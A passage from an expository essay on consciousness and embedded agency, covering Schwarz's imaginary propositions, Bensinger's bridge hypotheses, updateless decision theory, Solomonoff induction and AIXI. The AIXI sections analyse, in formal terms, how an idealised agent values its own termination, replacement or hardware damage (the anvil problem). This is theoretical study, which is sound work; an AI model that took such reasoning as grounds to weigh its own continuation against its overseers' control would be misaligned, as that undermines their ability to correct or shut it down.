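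In the comments on that post, the philosopher Tristan Haze asked whether the explanation supports this conclusion. A chair exists because of how some particles are arranged, although "chair" doesn't mean anything about particles, and Haze asked why facts about pain shouldn't hold because of physical facts in the same way. Schwarz answered that someone with a complete physical description could in principle deduce that there is a chair, whereas no physical description entails an imaginary proposition. Haze also pointed out that we count mathematical claims as true although they don't describe the physical world. Schwarz replied that we can deduce those from no assumptions, while whether someone is in pain seems to depend on how things happen to be.

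Schwarz admitted that his assumptions were very controversial, and type-B materialists would reject his assumption about deduction. They could accept everything about the robot and add that the proposition *I* refers to the sensor state that causes it. *I* would then be true whenever s occurs, and qualia would be physical. Schwarz came close to this view in the comments under an earlier post, also called *Imaginary Foundations*. A reader had objected that we can be certain of our experiences, so ordinary conditioning on the experience would be enough. Schwarz replied that experiences are plausibly events in the brain, and nobody becomes certain of detailed neurochemistry by opening their eyes. He suggested that imaginary propositions might be primitive ways of thinking about those events. If they are, it is hard to see why they wouldn't represent anything. The case against phenomenal facts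 therefore depends on a theory of meaning, and the robot's design doesn't settle it.

Haze (2023), in *Modal Inertness and the Zombie Argument*, nevertheless uses Schwarz's conclusion to reject a premise of the zombie argument that is not usually challenged, that physicalism is false if zombies are possible. He had sketched the idea in a blog post, *Imaginary Foundations, the Zombie Argument, and Modal Inertness* (2019). Haze can grant that zombies are both conceivable and possible, because if "someone is in pain" doesn't describe the world, then adding its denial to a full physical description still describes the same world. If Chalmers insists that his sentence does describe the world, Haze replies that our certainty belongs to the imaginary proposition and doesn't support that sentence, so we may all be zombies in Chalmers's sense.

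Haze notices that compound sentences raise a problem, because it is unclear what "it is raining or I am in pain" describes if only half of it is about the world. Schwarz suggested to him that a sentence is true of a possible world if it is true under at least one way of adding answers to all the imaginary questions. But on that rule "I am in pain" and "I am not in pain" are each true of every possible world. An anaesthetic would then change a patient's nerves and behaviour without changing whether the world is one in which he is in pain, a consequence that Haze may accept but few patients would.

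### How much certainty explains

François Kammerer objects that we are not as certain of our experiences as the model implies. He points to people who mistake cold for pain or overestimate how much detail they see, and to illusionists. In *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, Schwarz answers that these are mistakes about how to classify or describe an experience. Similarly, someone can know exactly what gnocchi are but be unsure whether they count as pasta, or look at 14 pens on a desk and think there are 15. Schwarz thinks illusionists deny only that experiences fit a certain theoretical description.

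One of Schwarz's students at Edinburgh suggested a harder case, in which one half of a split-brain patient's brain has an experience of red and the other half may reasonably say that it doesn't know whether the patient is having one. Schwarz accepts that the model can't explain this and says people work only somewhat like the ideal robot. His replies keep the certainty but leave it with little content, since each of us is certain of *something* but may be wrong about whether it is pain.

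Kammerer also argues that certainty doesn't explain why experiences seem to be directly presented to us. People can be certain of a theorem, or of a delusion, without any such impression. Schwarz agrees, and says the impression arises because the stimulus causes the certainty without any reasoning. In the comments, Kammerer replies that high confidence, without certainty, would create the same impression if it arose in the same way. If so, the impression depends on direct, uninferred input, and Bayes's rule has less to do with it.

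Chalmers, who proposed a direct-access explanation, thinks direct access is not enough to explain why experience puzzles us, because we also seem to know our beliefs directly and they puzzle us much less. Schwarz can answer this better than most, because in his model only sensory input gets imaginary propositions. Full certainty may also help explain why people resist illusionism about experience more than about colour, since the robot is never quite sure that the wall is red but is completely sure of the imaginary proposition I after sensory input s.

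The model also doesn't explain why a reddish look should count in favour of a red wall. With strange enough starting probabilities, the robot could treat s as evidence that the wall is blue or, in Schwarz's example, that Johannes Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe. Exact conditioning also takes far too much computation for a brain, which would have to approximate it. Plenty of machines update on sensor readings without puzzling over them. The robot puzzles over its readings only if its sensor tags are available to a system that reasons and talks about what exists, and Schwarz assumes this connection without testing it.

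### Qualia as inferences

Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019), in *Bayesing Qualia*, give a related explanation in which the brain infers qualia rather than receiving them as input. They describe the brain as a series of levels, each of which infers what is causing the activity in the level below. Redness and pain are latent variables, which the brain infers as a sailor might infer the wind from the movement of the water. These inferences are in the middle of the hierarchy, and the brain treats them as especially certain because an animal that stopped to question the redness of a predator's beak might not survive.

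More advanced agents realise that such a state doesn't determine what is out there. They can hold it fixed while they consider whether they are seeing a fountain of water, a fountain of vodka or a dream. Clark and colleagues think this leads them to represent the middle level as something special and irreducible. In the lamp example, the robot would first infer "redness" from s with great confidence, and then ask whether the wall or the lamp caused it.

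The two designs look much alike once Schwarz attaches his tags to the results of earlier processing. The disagreement is more about what to call the result. If qualia are inferred states of the brain, they exist and are physical, but Schwarz says that nothing in reality corresponds to his imaginary propositions.

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, think Clark and colleagues have left out other people. Fernando and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, trace the puzzle to a strong human desire to be understood:

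1. People want others to grasp what their experiences are like, so they invent words, pictures and gestures for them.
2. These can carry only a small part of the experience. The optic nerve transmits about 10 million bits per second, while someone reading at an ordinary speed takes in about 190. (The paper calls this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but it is nearly five.)
3. However many words people coin, something is always left over.
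4. They conclude that no explanation of experience could be satisfactory.

This accounts for ineffability without any certainty or special tags, but it explains less convincingly why experience seems non-physical. A heap of gravel also has far more detail than anyone could put into words, and nobody thinks that physics leaves that detail out. If the puzzle came from lost information, a crowded street should seem more mysterious than a plain red wall, but plain red is usually enough to puzzle philosophers. Fernando and colleagues accept that their account of why people keep asking about the hard problem doesn't show whether the problem is real.

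Schwarz thinks that a being without language could still be puzzled about consciousness, since the puzzle comes from how it processes its senses. Fernando and colleagues think instead that the idea of qualia arises only once people have shared words for their experiences. Their evidence includes Oliver Sacks's account of Joseph, a deaf boy who started school at eleven without any language. He could draw and play noughts and crosses, but he couldn't grasp what a question was. This is weak support, because a child who doesn't understand questions won't ask about qualia, whatever his experience seems like to him.

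Artificial agents might provide a better test. Fernando and colleagues suggest rewarding them for making their internal states understandable to others. Researchers could build agents with sensor tags, give only some of them this reward, and see which ones came to report that something about their perception was left unexplained. In the group's experiments so far, simulated agents rewarded for influencing each other and being influenced in return preferred each other's company to that of inanimate objects. Those experiments didn't test whether the agents would report anything about their perception.

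## Linking an agent's perceptions to the world it infers

Schwarz's robot can learn about walls and lamps only because it starts with probabilities that connect its sensor tags to them, and his model doesn't specify where those probabilities should come from. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger 2013) treats this as a problem for anyone who wants to build an artificial scientist, and develops ideas that Yudkowsky first posted on Facebook.

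To test a theory of the world, an agent has to compare what the theory implies with its data. The theory may be about atoms or quantum fields, but the data come in whatever form the agent's senses produce, such as red and green. Bensinger calls this mismatch a type error, like adding a number to a word in a program. A bridge rule removes the error by stating which data go with which states of the world, and a bridge hypothesis is a bridge rule that the agent believes but can revise.

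### A grid seen in three colours

Bensinger's imaginary agent, Cai, receives four patches of colour at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai assumes that its world is a three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, black or grey. Each tile's next behaviour depends only on the tiles that share an edge with it. Cai thinks it is the black tile in the middle, and guesses that the four patches come from the tiles below it, to its left, above it and to its right, in that order.

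Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades, but a white tile with white on one side and grey on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only the first of these laws, so grey and white tiles exchange shades and nothing else changes. To make up for this, its bridge includes an exception in which a grey tile above Cai looks cyan, as if it were black.

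The table shows both hypotheses applied to Cai's data. When a grey tile has two white neighbours, an exchange turns the grey tile white and both neighbours grey, unless another law applies.

| Moment | Below, left, above, right | The grid according to A | The grid according to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta | Right tile grey | Right tile grey |
| 2 | Cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | Upper-right corner grey | Upper-right corner grey |
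| 3 | Cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | Right tile grey, tile above Cai black | Right tile and tile above Cai grey |
| 4 | Cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | Upper-right corner grey | Both upper corners grey |
| 5 | Not yet seen | Predicts cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | Predicts cyan, magenta, cyan, magenta |

At moment 3, Cai sees cyan above it for the first time. Under hypothesis A, a white tile in the world turned black. Under hypothesis B, the tile is grey and Cai's senses are misleading. The two hypotheses fit all four moments equally well, but they give different predictions of what Cai will see on its left next.

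### What a complicated bridge should cost

Cai could wait for moment 5, but it may have to act before then, and some rival hypotheses never make different predictions. A common way to choose is to prefer the simpler hypothesis. Cai can count the bits needed to write each one down and halve its starting probability for every extra bit. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, treats programs this way. The numbers in this table are invented.

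| | Physics | Bridge | Total | Total if bridge bits count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Hypothesis B | 25 | 20 | 45 | 65 |

If all bits count equally, B is 5 bits shorter, so Cai should favour it by 32 to 1 (2⁵ to 1). If bridge bits count double, A is 5 bits shorter, and Cai should favour A by the same ratio. If these are the only two candidates, doubling the weight of bridge bits lowers Cai's confidence that it will see magenta on its left from 97% to 3%, although its data are the same. The hypotheses tie when a bridge bit counts as much as one and a half bits of physics.

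Evidence can correct a bad choice of weights. If Cai's senses were noisy, and what Cai perceived at each moment were twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under its rival, five moments would offset starting odds of 32 to 1 against the true one. But evidence can't correct the weights if both hypotheses always predict the same data. The Alignment Forum's entry *Naturalized Induction* lists how to choose reasonable starting probabilities for bridge hypotheses as an open problem.

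Bensinger describes problems at both extremes of penalizing a bridge's complexity. If bridge bits carried no penalty, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. The physics would be very short, and the bridge could fit any data. But the hypothesis would be useless for prediction, because a bridge that continues with magenta would be penalized no more than one that continues with yellow.

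Once bridge bits carry a penalty, a bridge like that soon incurs a large one. Four patches in three colours can form 81 patterns, so listing each moment separately takes about 6.3 bits per moment. After eight moments the list would take about 51 bits, more than A or B needs in total.

One of Bensinger's readers made a related point with an example from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. Under some very complicated code, the movements of the atoms in a rock spell out all of Cai's experiences so far, so Cai might wonder whether it is the rock. A code fitted to past experiences will almost certainly get the next few wrong, so Cai would have to keep patching the code to go on believing that it was a rock, and every patch would make the hypothesis less probable.

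If the penalty for each bit of a bridge is far too high, Cai will choose the shortest possible bridge, in which a thing exists exactly when Cai experiences it. Cai would then believe that the world consists of cyan, yellow and magenta patches. A robot that reasoned this way would conclude that a white wall turns red when someone switches on a red lamp, and that a tomato stops existing when the camera turns away. The laws for when tomatoes appear and disappear would be extremely long, but the robot would accept them to make the bridge a few bits shorter.

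### Bridges to the agent's own hardware

Cai's model of itself as one black tile is incomplete, because a tile with three possible states can't carry out Cai's computations. Either those computations happen outside the grid, or the world is more complicated than Cai thinks. To predict its own behaviour, Cai needs to find out which part of the world performs these computations.

People also had to discover that their experiences were linked to their brains. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood. Anatomists later opened other people's heads, looked at the tissue through microscopes and inferred that their own heads contained the same kind of organ doing the same job. They relied on a link between what they saw and the tissue under the lens, and used it to infer a link between their experiences and their own brains.

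Bridges can also link other things. A machine might sense how much memory it is using, which would be evidence that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. A bridge can connect a decision with the movement that follows, or one sense with another. Bensinger gives the example of someone who sees yellow whenever he tastes isoamyl acetate, the chemical that gives bananas much of their smell.

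An AI could almost link its perceptions to the world it infers. It might translate its visual field into ones and zeros, examine its transistors under a microscope, and find that each is always at one of two voltages. It would then only need to know whether the positive voltage is a 1 or a 0. That is a single bit of information, but Bensinger does not see how the AI could do without it.

He also rejects building in the right answer as an axiom, because designers aren't certain how a machine's perceptual states arise from physics, and its hardware may change. Suppose the robot with the camera starts out 99% sure that "red here now" goes with 0.7 volts on the wire, and gives a 1% chance that it goes with 0.3 volts. Someone then fits a new camera, and every time the robot logs red, its probe reads 0.3, which is ten times as likely if the second bridge is right. After two such readings the robot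 considers the bridges about equally likely, and after four it favours the second by about 100 to 1. A robot that held the first bridge as an axiom would have to keep treating these readings as probe errors.

### What a bridge means on different views of qualia

According to Bensinger, a bridge hypothesis can be that a physical state causes an experience, that the state is the experience, or only that the two occur together. A dualist could therefore treat the robot's bridge between "red here now" and 0.7 volts as a law of nature, while an identity theorist could treat it as an identity. An illusionist could treat it as a link between the voltage and a log entry, with no felt red involved.

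The same probabilities and updating rule would work for all three readings. Designers who want the robot to predict its log from its circuits could choose the neutral reading and leave the metaphysics to others, as Chandaria and colleagues similarly recommend for the mapping problem.

The readings might still affect whether the robot should count a bridge's bits. A dualist's law belongs in a full description of the world, beside the laws of physics, so its bits should count. An identity theorist could argue that identities add nothing to the world, so their bits shouldn't. A reader of *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a 2025 post about simplicity and theories of consciousness, similarly suggested that if the facts about experience follow necessarily from physical laws, a description of the world needn't specify the bridge. But if the robot didn't count the bits in identities, the apricot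 problem would return, since the robot could say that each experience just is the state of some atom in the fruit. Even if only one identity is true, the robot has to pick it out from many candidates, and it needs some reason to try the simple ones first.

The robot could safely leave out the bridge between its perceptions and the world it infers if it could deduce that bridge from the physics. Type-A materialists, who include illusionists, think this deduction is possible in principle. Type-B materialists deny that it is, so their robot needs the same explicit bridge as the dualist's.

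The readings also affect what the robot may conclude about itself. An illusionist would want it to be able to discover that an entry such as "felt green present" is always false. Someone who thinks we can't be wrong about our qualia might forbid that conclusion. A robot designed either way could be certain that the entry had occurred, so it could use the entry in the same way to learn about lawns.

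### Whether an agent could drop its bridges

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger called bridge hypotheses extremely awkward, partly because designers might penalise them by the wrong amount. He also worried that a framework that works for one kind of brain might fail to predict the new experiences someone would have if their visual cortex were extended onto different hardware. A permanent division between sensations and the world also sounds like dualism. A physical agent that understands itself completely might seem to need only one vocabulary.

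Bensinger replies that having only one world doesn't require having only one way to represent it. People kept their mental vocabulary after they began to explain minds physically, and an agent might similarly keep using its original labels alongside physical ones after learning that both refer to the same things.

He also argues that perceptions and expectations have different jobs, and considers what happens to Cai without each part:

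- Without expectations, it would experience a sequence of colours forever and never consider what they predict.
- Without perceptions, it would have a fixed set of beliefs about the world and no new information.
- Without a bridge, it would have both, but would throw away its data because nothing connected them to its beliefs.

So an agent that learns about the world needs something that connects the two, but it may not need a separate hypothesis for the purpose. A reader of the 2013 post pointed out that Cai could write A or B as a single Python program that predicts its colours. Two programs with the same predictions would be equivalent as far as Cai's data are concerned, even if only one of them had a distinct part called "bridge". This has an advantage, since Cai would just count the bits in the whole program and couldn't give the bridge the wrong relative weight. (The count would still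 depend on the programming language.)

The single program is less helpful if Cai cares about the tiles themselves. Suppose Cai's goal is to turn as many tiles grey as it can. It then has to know which part of the program describes the tiles and which part describes how they look to it, because under Hypothesis B it could be surrounded by grey tiles and see cyan. An agent that cares only about the colours it sees can ignore the difference.

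In a comment on Bensinger's 2014 post, a reader called Manfred described an agent at the opposite extreme, which records each perception as a change in its model of the world and keeps no separate list of sensations. When it perceived cyan, the agent would still need a rule for deciding which tile in its model to change, and to what. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) instead takes the basic question to be what someone should expect to experience next, not what the world is like.

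### Choosing a policy without updating

Bensinger knew of only one proposal that might avoid bridges altogether, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do for each possible input, by working out what would happen in each possible world if its program followed that policy. It doesn't revise its beliefs when data arrive.

Suppose the robot has to keep ripe tomatoes and discard green ones. It gives a probability of 0.8 to a world in which ripe tomatoes produce signal 1 and green ones produce signal 0, and 0.2 to a world in which the wiring is reversed. Sorting correctly scores 1 and sorting the wrong way round scores −1. The policy "keep on 1, discard on 0" has an average value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the opposite policy has a value of −0.6. The robot follows the better policy without concluding from a signal that a tomato is ripe.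 Its descriptions of the two worlds now include what would otherwise have been its bridge hypotheses.

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev explained how this could extend to the agent's own hardware. The agent knows its own source code, and one of its possible worlds might be a huge cellular automaton that contains a computer running that code. Nobody tells the agent where the computer is. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program follows this policy, the automaton will do that". To complete such a proof, it has to discover that some events in the automaton behave like its inputs and outputs, and in doing so it would find its own transistors.

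Wei Dai concluded that agents need no special bridges. He started from the fact that logical truths have physical consequences. For example, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2 (Fermat's Last Theorem), so any working computer that searches for such numbers will fail. What an agent's program does with a given input is also a logical fact, with consequences for every machine that runs the program. The agent may be unsure which machines run it, just as we may be unsure whether some computer is really searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem, but an intelligent agent has to handle that kind of uncertainty anyway.

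Yudkowsky agreed that this might be part of the answer, but not that it was a full solution. Nobody had built the general mathematical reasoning ability the agent would need, or stated exactly how it should recognise a process equivalent to itself. Wei Dai's argument seems to show that bridges to hardware are a special case of the more general problem of deciding when a physical process runs a given program, but it doesn't solve that problem.

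The approach also has a drawback, which Slepnev pointed out. Because the agent values states of the world, its designers have to describe what they want in terms of the world's most basic parts. People who want paperclips know how paperclips look, but not how to pick them out in a description of quantum fields. If the designers instead define the goal by what the agent perceives, they again need a bridge, meaning a theory of which perceptions occur in which worlds.

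### Finding yourself by what you do

In *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld (2017) doubted that a bridge from an agent's perceptions to its hardware could be right or wrong. He suspected that there is no objective fact about whether a physical process runs a particular program, because such a claim seems untestable.

In the first case, you and a similar agent with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing yours creates 1 unit of value, and pressing the other agent's destroys 50. You know that the agent in the first room is you, but not whether the agent in the second room also counts as you. If it does, you might be in either room, so you shouldn't press. If it doesn't, the answer depends on your decision theory. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your action matter, so you should press. Evidential decision theory is based on what your action indicates,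 so under it you shouldn't press if the other agent is likely to do whatever you do.

In the second case, there are two possible worlds, and each contains only one of the two rooms. Suppose you think the worlds are equally likely. If the agent in the second world would be you, pressing has an average value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5. If it wouldn't be you, your existence shows that you are in the first world, and pressing is worth 1. The answers of both decision theories now depend entirely on the bridge.

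Oesterheld considered a behaviourist bridge, on which a physical process runs a program to the extent that its results match the program's output. The robot could look for machines that do what it does, without asking what their states feel like or how they work inside. His main objection was that processes with the same output can differ inside. Insertion sort takes one item at a time and inserts it where it belongs, while merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half and then combines them. They always produce the same sorted list, but Oesterheld thought that their "subjective experiences" (his quotation marks) would be very different. Another difficulty is that a single number can't capture all the ways two processes can be related, although one could require a perfect match.

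He returned to the idea a month later in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*. The idea seems more promising for making decisions than for explaining qualia. If Ben is spectrum-inverted but always chooses as Anna does, she can infer his choice from her own, which is what she needs to know in the button cases, but she can't infer how his tomato looks to him.

In the September post, Oesterheld preferred to avoid the bridge by adding to every possible world an imaginary, non-physical entity that runs the agent's program. The agent acts as if it were certain that it is this entity, and considers which events in each world correlate with the entity's choices. It never has to decide which worlds contain it, but it also can't learn anything from the fact that it exists. In the case with two worlds, it refuses to press the button even if the agent in the second world obviously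 doesn't run its program. Oesterheld admitted that mapping yourself to a fiction is, in a way, a very wrong bridge. Wei Dai commented that updateless decision theory already included this kind of approach and seemed simpler.

### Whether simplicity favours physics over computation

If shorter bridges are more probable, counting bits might also help to choose between theories of consciousness. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* reconstructs an argument for this from a talk by a blogger called cube_flipper. Computationalism, a form of functionalism, says that what it is like to be a brain depends only on the computations it carries out. The post calls the rival view "physicalist", but means something narrower than physicalism in general, namely that experience is a specific and fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. "Substrate theory" is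 a less confusing name for it. The argument runs:

1. If Solomonoff induction would favour a belief, so should we.
2. To predict our observations, we should use a model with three parts: the physics of the whole world, a bridge that says what it is like to be any given region of space and time, and a pointer to the region that is you.
3. A computational bridge is more complex than a substrate bridge.
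4. The substrate bridge fits our experience at least as well.
5. Our theory of consciousness should be the same as our theory of the bridge.
6. So we should prefer substrate theory to computationalism.

If the computational bridge needed 20 extra bits, the odds against it would be about a million to one. The reason for premise 3 is that both bridges have to find something in the physics, but the computational one then has to interpret it. In an ordinary computer, electrical components make up logic gates, the gates run machine code, and the machine code runs programs in other languages. Computationalists think the number of layers makes no difference to experience, but a bridge that describes every layer gets longer with each one.

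The post sides with the computationalists and rejects premise 3, arguing that there is probably a short general definition of what it takes to run a computation. But there is no agreed definition, and the post concedes that even a short one might be impossible to compute with. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that symbolic computation isn't an intrinsic physical process. This is close to Oesterheld's suspicion, but Lerchner concludes that AI can simulate consciousness without having it, while Oesterheld looked for a way to make decisions without the bridge.

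Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether the method justifies preferring simple hypotheses. Bit counts also depend on the language the hypotheses are written in, and a language with a short word for "computation" would shorten the computationalist's hypothesis.

Another reply is that substrate bridges could become long too. If a person's mind moved repeatedly to new kinds of hardware while carrying out the same computation, a substrate theorist who wanted to say that the person's experience stayed the same would need a new bridge for each kind. But substrate theorists can answer that the experience would change. Experimenters could test this by altering the electromagnetic field in someone's brain without changing the computation. According to the post, cube_flipper would welcome the experiment and expects to notice a difference. But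 if the computation determines what people say, the subject will report no change whichever theory is true, and a substrate theorist can reply that the report is mistaken.

The author has no objection to premise 5, but it needs more support than the post gives it. A bridge in Bensinger's sense has to predict an agent's data. For the robot, the shortest bridge might just read the voltage on the wire behind its camera, because that is where the data arrive. This would give the robot a good reason to expect "red here now" whenever the wire is at 0.7 volts, but no reason to think that a wire at 0.7 volts in a toaster experiences red.

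## Formal models of agents inside and outside their world

A robot designed only to predict its own log has no need to model what in the world produces that log. Solomonoff induction and AIXI are idealised designs for learners with this aim. They would predict and plan extraordinarily well if anyone could run them, but neither can treat its own computation as something that happens in the world it learns about. Several newer designs try to model the agent as part of its world, and they differ in how they handle its perceptions.

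### Solomonoff induction

Suppose the robot writes its log as a string of symbols, with 1 for red and 0 for anything else. Ray Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol by considering every program that could have printed the string so far, and giving shorter programs more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the probability that the data begin with a string x roughly as follows:

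M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), adding over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Here l(p) is the length of program p in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. The programs run on one universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

Suppose the log is 1010 and only two programs fit it. A 5-bit program alternates 1 and 0 forever, so it would print 1 next. An 8-bit program prints 1010 and then only 0s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. If the next symbol is 0, the shorter program is ruled out.

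The full method uses every possible program, and no computer could carry it out. But if the best rule for the data takes 1,000 bits to write down, the method is guaranteed to need at most about 1,000 bits of evidence to catch up with someone who knew the rule from the start. No computable method can guarantee this for every computable pattern, because someone could always write a program that runs the method and prints whichever symbol the method gives the lower probability.

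Some programs stop printing after a few symbols, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. We can interpret the missing probability as the probability that the data end. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

### AIXI

Hutter turned this method of prediction into an agent in 2000. AIXI's programs take the agent's actions as input and print percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. Suppose the robot sorts tomatoes, and someone rewards it for sorting them correctly. If the robot were AIXI, it would repeat this loop:

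1. It receives a percept, such as "red" with a reward of 1.
2. It drops every program that would have printed a different percept after the same actions, and rescales the weights of the rest.
3. It uses the remaining programs to work out how much reward each plan would bring on average, up to some final step m.
4. It carries out the first action of the best plan, and the environment answers with a new percept.

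Let ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) be the total weight of the programs that print percepts e₁ to eₘ when they receive actions a₁ to aₘ. If the data never end, AIXI chooses its action aₜ at step t by finding

max over aₜ, Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, … of (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ),

where r is the reward in each percept. In other words, AIXI averages over the percepts that might come next, assumes that it will respond to each of them with the best available action, and repeats this up to step m.

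### Why AIXI is a Cartesian agent

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, but he doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

In 2014 Bensinger called agents like this Cartesian because they cannot locate their own computations in the world. AIXI and its environment only exchange symbols. One of AIXI's programs can describe a room containing a computer, including the heat the computer gives off, but it can't include the process that chooses AIXI's actions. The program receives those actions as outside input, as a game receives button presses. AIXI is also uncomputable, so none of its programs could work out everything AIXI will do. Bensinger concluded that no evidence could ever convince AIXI that it exists.

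Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a chosen length, but it is itself longer than that, so it isn't among its own hypotheses either. It is also impractical, because with programs of up to 1,000 bits, each choice would take more than 10^300 steps.

AIXI's planning formula selects every later action with a "max", so AIXI plans as though it will choose the best action at every future step. It has no hypothesis in which a power surge alters its computation and makes it choose badly.

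An AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger anonymously thought AIXI could represent such changes another way. Suppose that after step 718, choosing to stretch out the left arm stretches out the right one. That is another computable environment, so AIXI can learn about it. AIXI will still believe that it chose the left arm, and will see the right one move.

This reply covers replaced software as well as swapped arms. AIXI could consider an environment in which its choices have no effect after step 718 and another program moves the robot, which would fairly describe the replacement. The reply works less well for an agent with limited computing power. A practical approximation using the same formula would assume that its future choices were already the best ones, so it would see no benefit in a faster processor and no harm in a slower one. Bensinger listed this lack of interest in upgrades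 among the symptoms of a Cartesian design.

### The anvil problem

Another symptom is what Yudkowsky called the anvil problem. Bensinger imagined people rewarding AIXI for scientific discoveries and then letting it design its own experiments. It drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. His explanation depends on the lengths of programs:

1. Suppose the shortest program that fits everything AIXI has seen so far is 500 bits long, and it goes on printing percepts for ever.
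2. A program on which the data end when the anvil lands has to print the same past. It also needs an instruction to stop and a description of when to do so. Suppose this takes 12 more bits.
3. Both programs fit the past equally well, so AIXI favours the first by 2¹², or 4,096, to 1.
4. AIXI can't learn that this was a mistake, because if the data do end, it receives nothing more to learn from.

Step 4 distinguishes death from other events. A program in which the room goes dark when someone flips a switch is also longer than one in which the light always stays on. But AIXI can watch someone flip the switch, which rules out the shorter program.

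Step 2 is more doubtful. It is plausible for a program that only describes patterns in the percepts. But a program that simulates the whole room, including the wire behind the camera, contains the laws that determine what an anvil does to a wire. It could predict, without any special instruction about anvils, that the wire will read zero volts from the moment an anvil crushes it. AIXI could learn these laws by watching anvils land on other machines.

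The anonymous specialist made the related point that, for planning purposes, receiving no more percepts is not really different from receiving "black" forever with some fixed reward, and AIXI considers every computable version of that. The specialist added that no learner knows an anvil is dangerous before learning something about anvils, and that this has nothing to do with knowing one's own algorithm. Trainers could use bad rewards to teach AIXI to avoid small risks first, much as parents teach their children.

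The gap in Solomonoff's probabilities lets AIXI represent death more directly. Wyeth and Hutter's general formula for a plan's value adds up the rewards at each step, multiplied by the probability of reaching that step. A future adds nothing after it ends, so the end of the data has the same value as a reward of 0 forever.

Suppose AIXI expects ten more steps if it leaves the anvil alone. If it drops the anvil, it believes its data will end at once with probability 0.9 and continue for the same ten steps with probability 0.1. If every step brings a reward of 1, leaving the anvil alone is worth 10 and dropping it is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If every step brings −1 instead, the values are −10 and −1, so AIXI drops the anvil. Subtracting 2 from every reward therefore switches AIXI from avoiding death to seeking it, although the same change would not affect the choices of an agent that could not die.

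AIXI may not give death a sensible probability. Each new percept rules out the programs that would have stopped by then, so the longer AIXI survives, the higher the probability it tends to give to receiving more data. Some versions of Solomonoff's method rescale the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to 1. An agent that uses one of these versions gives zero probability to its data ending, so it can only represent death as an endless run of some symbol.

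### How far the comparison with dualism goes

Descartes thought that the mind and body affected each other through the pineal gland. AIXI's sensors and motors play a similar role, since they are the only connection between the computation that chooses its actions and the world. An AIXI that predicts more percepts after an anvil crushes its hardware resembles someone who expects to survive the death of his body.

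But AIXI has no theory of mind. Its formula leaves the process that chooses actions out of the environment, and a physicalist could write the same formula. Many modern dualists believe that laws of nature connect experiences with brains, so they expect a blow to the head to change what they experience and how well they think. A robot with dualist bridge hypotheses of this kind would leave the anvil alone. AIXI goes wrong because it has no hypotheses about how its computation depends on its hardware. An agent could have such hypotheses under almost any view of qualia.

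None of this requires AIXI to be conscious. Its percepts are symbols, and it would make the same choices whether or not it had qualia. So its mistakes about anvils are not evidence against qualia, and an agent that avoided those mistakes might or might not have qualia. Bensinger wrote that any sufficiently smart AI would need to be a physicalist, by which he meant that it would need hypotheses about which physical processes carry out its computations. An epiphenomenalist could accept all of those hypotheses and add that the processes also produce qualia.

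### Joint AIXI

An obvious fix is to make the agent predict its own actions too. According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it or analysed the idea in detail. Their version, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so each program must account for both.

This changes what the agent can learn from its own choices. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs it sets freely, so an action is not in itself evidence for one program over another. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to programs that predicted that action. Suppose all the robots in a warehouse share their batteries in one program, and none do in another. If joint AIXI considers sharing its own battery, the first program gains weight, and the agent becomes more confident that the other robots will share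 too. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

Their main negative result concerns a world where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives the chosen digit as its reward. A person would notice the pattern after a few steps. But for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of rewards shrinks towards 0 as the sequence gets longer. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are.

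Wyeth and Hutter also have a positive result for a version of joint AIXI that rescales the probabilities of the next symbol to add up to 1. In any deterministic world that ordinary AIXI could learn about, the probability this version assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever actions it takes, provided the data never end. They don't know whether anything similar holds in worlds that involve chance, but it seems unlikely to them.

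Together, the two results show what goes wrong in the world where the reward copies the action. The original joint AIXI keeps giving some probability to the data ending, rather than coming to expect the wrong digit. Rescaling removes the possibility of the data ending, which lets joint AIXI learn this simple world but also stops it from representing its own death as the end of its data.

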